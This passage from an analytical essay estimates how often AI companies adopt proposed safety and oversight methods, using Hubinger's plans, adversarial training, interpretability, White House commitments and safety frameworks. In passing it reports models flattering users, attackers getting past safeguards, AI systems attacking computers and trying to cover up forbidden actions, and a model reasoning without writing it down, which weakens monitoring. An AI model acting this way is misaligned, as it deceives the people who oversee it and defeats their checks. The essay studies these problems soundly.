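Companies adopted reward modelling partly because feedback is easy to collect. In 2020 Hubinger noted that the method needs people only to judge behaviour, which may be easier and more reliable than asking them to demonstrate it. Reward modelling also made models more useful to customers, which gave companies a commercial reason to adopt it that they would not have for a method that only reduces a distant danger.

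The method was adopted quickly but did not solve the original problem. Models trained on human approval sometimes flatter users, and people cannot reliably rate work they cannot check. Scalable oversight is an attempt to make ratings of such work more reliable.

Human feedback also can't be added to the eleven plans as a twelfth entry and counted as a success. It is a famous example because it succeeded, so adding it would be selecting on the outcome. A fair count of ingredients would have to include every ingredient in Hubinger's plans, including checks for unfamiliar situations and tests of whether a model selects answers based on their later consequences.

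### Attacks, proofs and looking inside models

Adversarial training has also spread widely. Developers create attacks meant to make a model behave harmfully, then train the model to resist them. Bengio and colleagues call the method "almost ubiquitously used" on state-of-the-art models. Relaxed adversarial training is much more demanding, because it needs an overseer who can judge how dangerous a model is without an example of the dangerous behaviour.

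Even ordinary adversarial training is only partly effective. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

The 2026 report found that two other methods, formal verification of AI models and interpretability, had seen little use in production systems. Formally verifying a model requires a proof about the behaviour of the model itself, unlike the AI-written proofs about ordinary software, and researchers could not yet produce one for large models. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Bengio and colleagues wrote that interpretability methods were not common in safety testing, and that nobody had shown they could compete with other ways of evaluating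 a model.

Newer evidence has made the finding on interpretability partly out of date. Anthropic has looked inside recent models for signs of deception and of awareness that they are being tested. It also included interpretability researchers in a team that assessed Claude Mythos Preview before staff could use the model in agentic tools. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the assessment, the team had 24 hours and ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel. The team did not catch the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring.

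Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, including investigating incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

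Demand for interpretability has grown partly because an easier method, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, is getting worse. Developers can often spot problems this way. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so developers may learn less from the text.

Lindsey describes his own team's work at one company. His account is enough to classify interpretability as in niche use, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the industry. The original goal of complete understanding is also still out of reach. As with Ada, the classification depends on whether the method is defined as the full research programme or just the useful parts of it.

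### What companies promised the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked companies' promises instead of research proposals. Fifteen companies made eight commitments on AI safety, security and public trust in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. A promise comes much later in the path to adoption than a research paper, since the company has already agreed to act.

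Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangers. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0 and Google with 76.7. Apple scored lowest with 13.3 per cent, though it had the least time to act. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0 per cent, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices better.

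| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92.2% | Many companies passed because they made no such models; the eight that did averaged 83.9% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a thief who copies them has the model. The paper gives the average score for protecting them as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but the higher figure cannot be right. Only five companies scored above zero, and none met all three indicators, so together they could have met at most 10 of a possible 48 indicators, or 20.8 per cent.

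The scores measure what companies disclosed, so they may understate what companies did. A company might protect its model weights well and have good reason to keep the details secret. The scores may also overstate the effect of the commitments. For example, every company published information about its models' capabilities, but that also helps sell the models. Wang and colleagues had no way to tell what the companies would have done without the commitments.

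### The chance of adoption within five years

A method for overseeing advanced AI may be useless if companies adopt it too late. The chance that they adopt a new proposal within five years is *p* × *F*(5), where *p* is the share of proposals that are eventually adopted and *F*(5) is the share of those adopted within five years.

To get a figure for *F*, suppose that companies adopt the same fraction of the remaining eventual successes each year. If the median delay is *m* years, half the successes come within *m* years, half of the rest within another *m* years, and so on:

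*F*(5) = 1 − 0.5^(5/*m*)

With a median delay of 20 years, *F*(5) is 0.159. If *p* is 30 per cent, the chance of adoption within five years is 0.30 × 0.159, or about 5 per cent. With a median delay of 2 years, *F*(5) is 0.823 and the chance is about 25 per cent.

| Share ever adopted (*p*) | Median delay 2 years | Median delay 5 years | Median delay 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
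| 30% | 24.7% | 15.0% | 4.8% |
| 67% | 55.2% | 33.5% | 10.7% |

All these inputs are illustrative. The 5 per cent value matches the share of promising laboratory findings that reached licensed use, and the 67 per cent value matches the share of transport recommendations that recipients carried out. The 30 per cent value is only a convenient number between them. Hubinger's list cannot narrow the range because its own rate could be anywhere from zero to 64 per cent.

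Some evidence suggests that delays in AI are short. Human feedback reached a mass product in less than six years, and at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, about two years after the first ones appeared. But a delay can be measured only once a method has been adopted. Most AI oversight proposals are less than ten years old, so twenty-year delays could not have appeared yet even if they were typical. Older precedents such as formal verification are evidence that long delays occur, but they come from fields where products change more slowly.

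The calculation is different for a method that companies have already ignored for six years, because the wait is itself evidence. The chance that they adopt it in the next five years is:

*p* × (*F*(11) − *F*(6)) / (1 − *p* × *F*(6))

The numerator is the chance of adoption between the sixth and eleventh years, and the denominator is the chance that the method was still unused after six years.

| Median delay | Chance of eventual adoption when new | Chance of eventual adoption after six unused years | Chance of adoption in the next five years |
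|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 20 years | 30% | 25.8% | 4.1% |

If delays are short, companies would probably have adopted the method already, so they are unlikely to adopt it now. Eventual adoption is more likely if delays are long, but it will probably take more than five years. In both cases, the chance of adoption in the next five years is about 4 per cent. Evidence that AI companies adopt methods quickly therefore raises the estimated chance of adoption for new proposals, but not for old ones that companies have passed over.

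The formula assumes a steady pace, so a sudden change in demand could make this estimate too low. The estimate also applies only to methods that companies have left unused, and nobody outside the companies can be sure of that for seven of Hubinger's eleven plans.

### Whether companies adopt only cheap measures

A common argument against research on demanding oversight methods is that companies will adopt only methods that burden them little. Hubinger's paper allows a small test of this argument, because it includes judgements about that burden from before anyone knew the outcomes. Hubinger considered whether a leading developer could train each kind of system without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would do the work people wanted.

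Hubinger thought that usefulness was perhaps the biggest doubt about both microscope AI and STEM AI. He also saw the limited range of narrow reward modelling as a potentially major concern. In 2026 the leading companies sell general-purpose agents, as one would expect from these judgements. Three cases are weak support, but nobody chose them after seeing the result.

Debate had stronger theoretical support, because researchers had proved that ideal debaters could lead a judge with limited computing time to the right answer on a very large class of problems. Hubinger warned that real models might never come close to this ideal, and that using a human judge would greatly limit the amount of training data. Despite this proof, debate has no confirmed use in training leading models.

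The scores for the White House commitments also fit the argument. Companies did best on reporting what their models could do and badly on protecting weights, which can require expensive changes to equipment, buildings and staffing.

But companies do sometimes make substantial sacrifices for safety. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic later chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because it was much more capable than earlier models, and gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. With Claude Opus 5.5, the company temporarily widened its safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, even though its filters were still blocking some harmless requests.

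These measures address dangers that companies could see in their own tests and that the public might blame them for. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) describes five kinds of protection against such dangers: filtering training data, further training, monitoring, limits on access, and tests before release. Methods such as debate are mainly for a different problem, which is that people accept AI work they cannot check. Companies may be slower to pay for a solution because these mistakes are hard to notice. The change at Anthropic's interpretability team followed several serious incidents, which suggests that visible failures can alter a company's priorities.

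### Whether adoption needs the force of law

Another argument is that, without regulation, companies will take up safety research unevenly. The evidence for unevenness is strong. Companies' scores on the White House commitments ranged from 13 to 83 per cent, and their safety frameworks also vary greatly.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. At least one company had already committed to each of those practices, so a lack of workable ideas cannot fully explain the low scores.

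Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promised in writing, and a company with a vague framework might still behave well. But they found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why, which a count of published frameworks would not show.

It is less clear that regulation would fix the problem. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, which discourages them from breaking promises but may also encourage them to promise less. European rules give companies more detailed requirements, but Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to judge the effects of most of these measures. Many managers ignored the military's Ada requirement even though it had the force of law.

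Regulators also need a way to check what companies do. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified gaps in the law, including in powers to access models and in independent verification of safety claims. Some in the industry support legal backing. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law" among the company's measures of success.

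### When a small chance is enough

Research can be justified despite a low adoption rate if the stakes are high and the research is cheap. A project with a 4 per cent chance of adoption is worth funding if adoption would do more than 25 times as much good as the project costs. An AI catastrophe would be so harmful that a method that made one even slightly less likely could easily meet that condition.

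Adoption is not enough for the project to make a difference. Suppose the chance of adoption is 0.04, the method has a one in two chance of working, and there is a one in four chance that nobody else would have developed it in time. The chance that the project makes the difference is then 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.5 per cent. The project may still be a good bet, but the benefit has to be more than 200 times the cost.

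The benefit in the calculation should be the good done by a sound method minus the expected harm from an unsound one. A company that adopts an unsound oversight method may trust a dangerous model, much as parents who followed the old advice on infant sleep put their babies at greater risk.

High stakes do not help a funder choose between projects either, because they apply to nearly all research on preventing an AI catastrophe. Projects differ in how likely the method is to work, how likely companies are to use it, and how much it costs to develop. If spending a little more to make a method easy to use raises its chance of adoption from 4 to 8 per cent, the expected benefit doubles. This may be a better use of money than inventing another method with the same 4 per cent chance.

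### Benefits without full adoption

Research can also be useful when nobody adopts the method it was meant to develop. It trains people, produces tools, and may contain parts that companies can use separately. For example, companies adopted human feedback, which is part of narrow reward modelling, without the limits on scope or the thorough inspections that Hubinger's plan also called for.

Anthropic's interpretability team is the best evidence for this argument. The team spent years on a long-term programme it never completed, and the company now uses the team's expertise to investigate unwanted behaviour. A yes-or-no count of adopted methods would list the original programme as still open and leave out this benefit.

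But the team worked inside a company that had the models, the incidents and a reason to use the results, so researchers elsewhere cannot count on their work being as easy to reuse. Funders also have to compare these indirect benefits with what the same people could have achieved by working on practical tools from the start. Lindsey's account is not enough to make that comparison, because the early research may have been necessary for the practical work that followed.

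The argument becomes impossible to test if any benefit counts as success, because almost every project trains someone or produces some code. To test it fairly, researchers would take all the safety projects that started in a given year, decide in advance which kinds of reuse count, and record how many projects led to them. They should also record uses that have little to do with safety, since human feedback, for example, helped make AI products more popular.

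### Whether AI can make adoption cheaper

AI systems may soon do much of the work of turning a safety proposal into something companies can use. The sudden growth in AI-written software proofs is a good precedent, because the labour of writing proofs had limited formal verification to niche uses for decades.

AI had a smaller effect on other research in September 2026. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was still far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, and the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. These findings concern AI research in general, so they do not rule out larger gains on well-defined tasks such as writing proofs.

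Cheaper labour also helps only if labour is the main obstacle. Engineers could use AI to build a debate system faster, but they would still need to know whether honest arguments usually win, which Hubinger called a very open question. Nobody can check AI-written research on oversight as reliably as automatic proof checkers can check AI-written proofs. People who rely on AI for this research therefore need some of the oversight methods they are trying to develop.

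AI labour may also shorten the time available. In the formula, *F* depends on the time available divided by the median delay. If AI halves the delay from 20 years to 10, but also brings the danger forward from five years away to two and a half, the chance of adoption in time is still about 5 per cent. AI improves that chance only if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up the development of dangerous systems, or makes companies willing to use methods they would otherwise never adopt.
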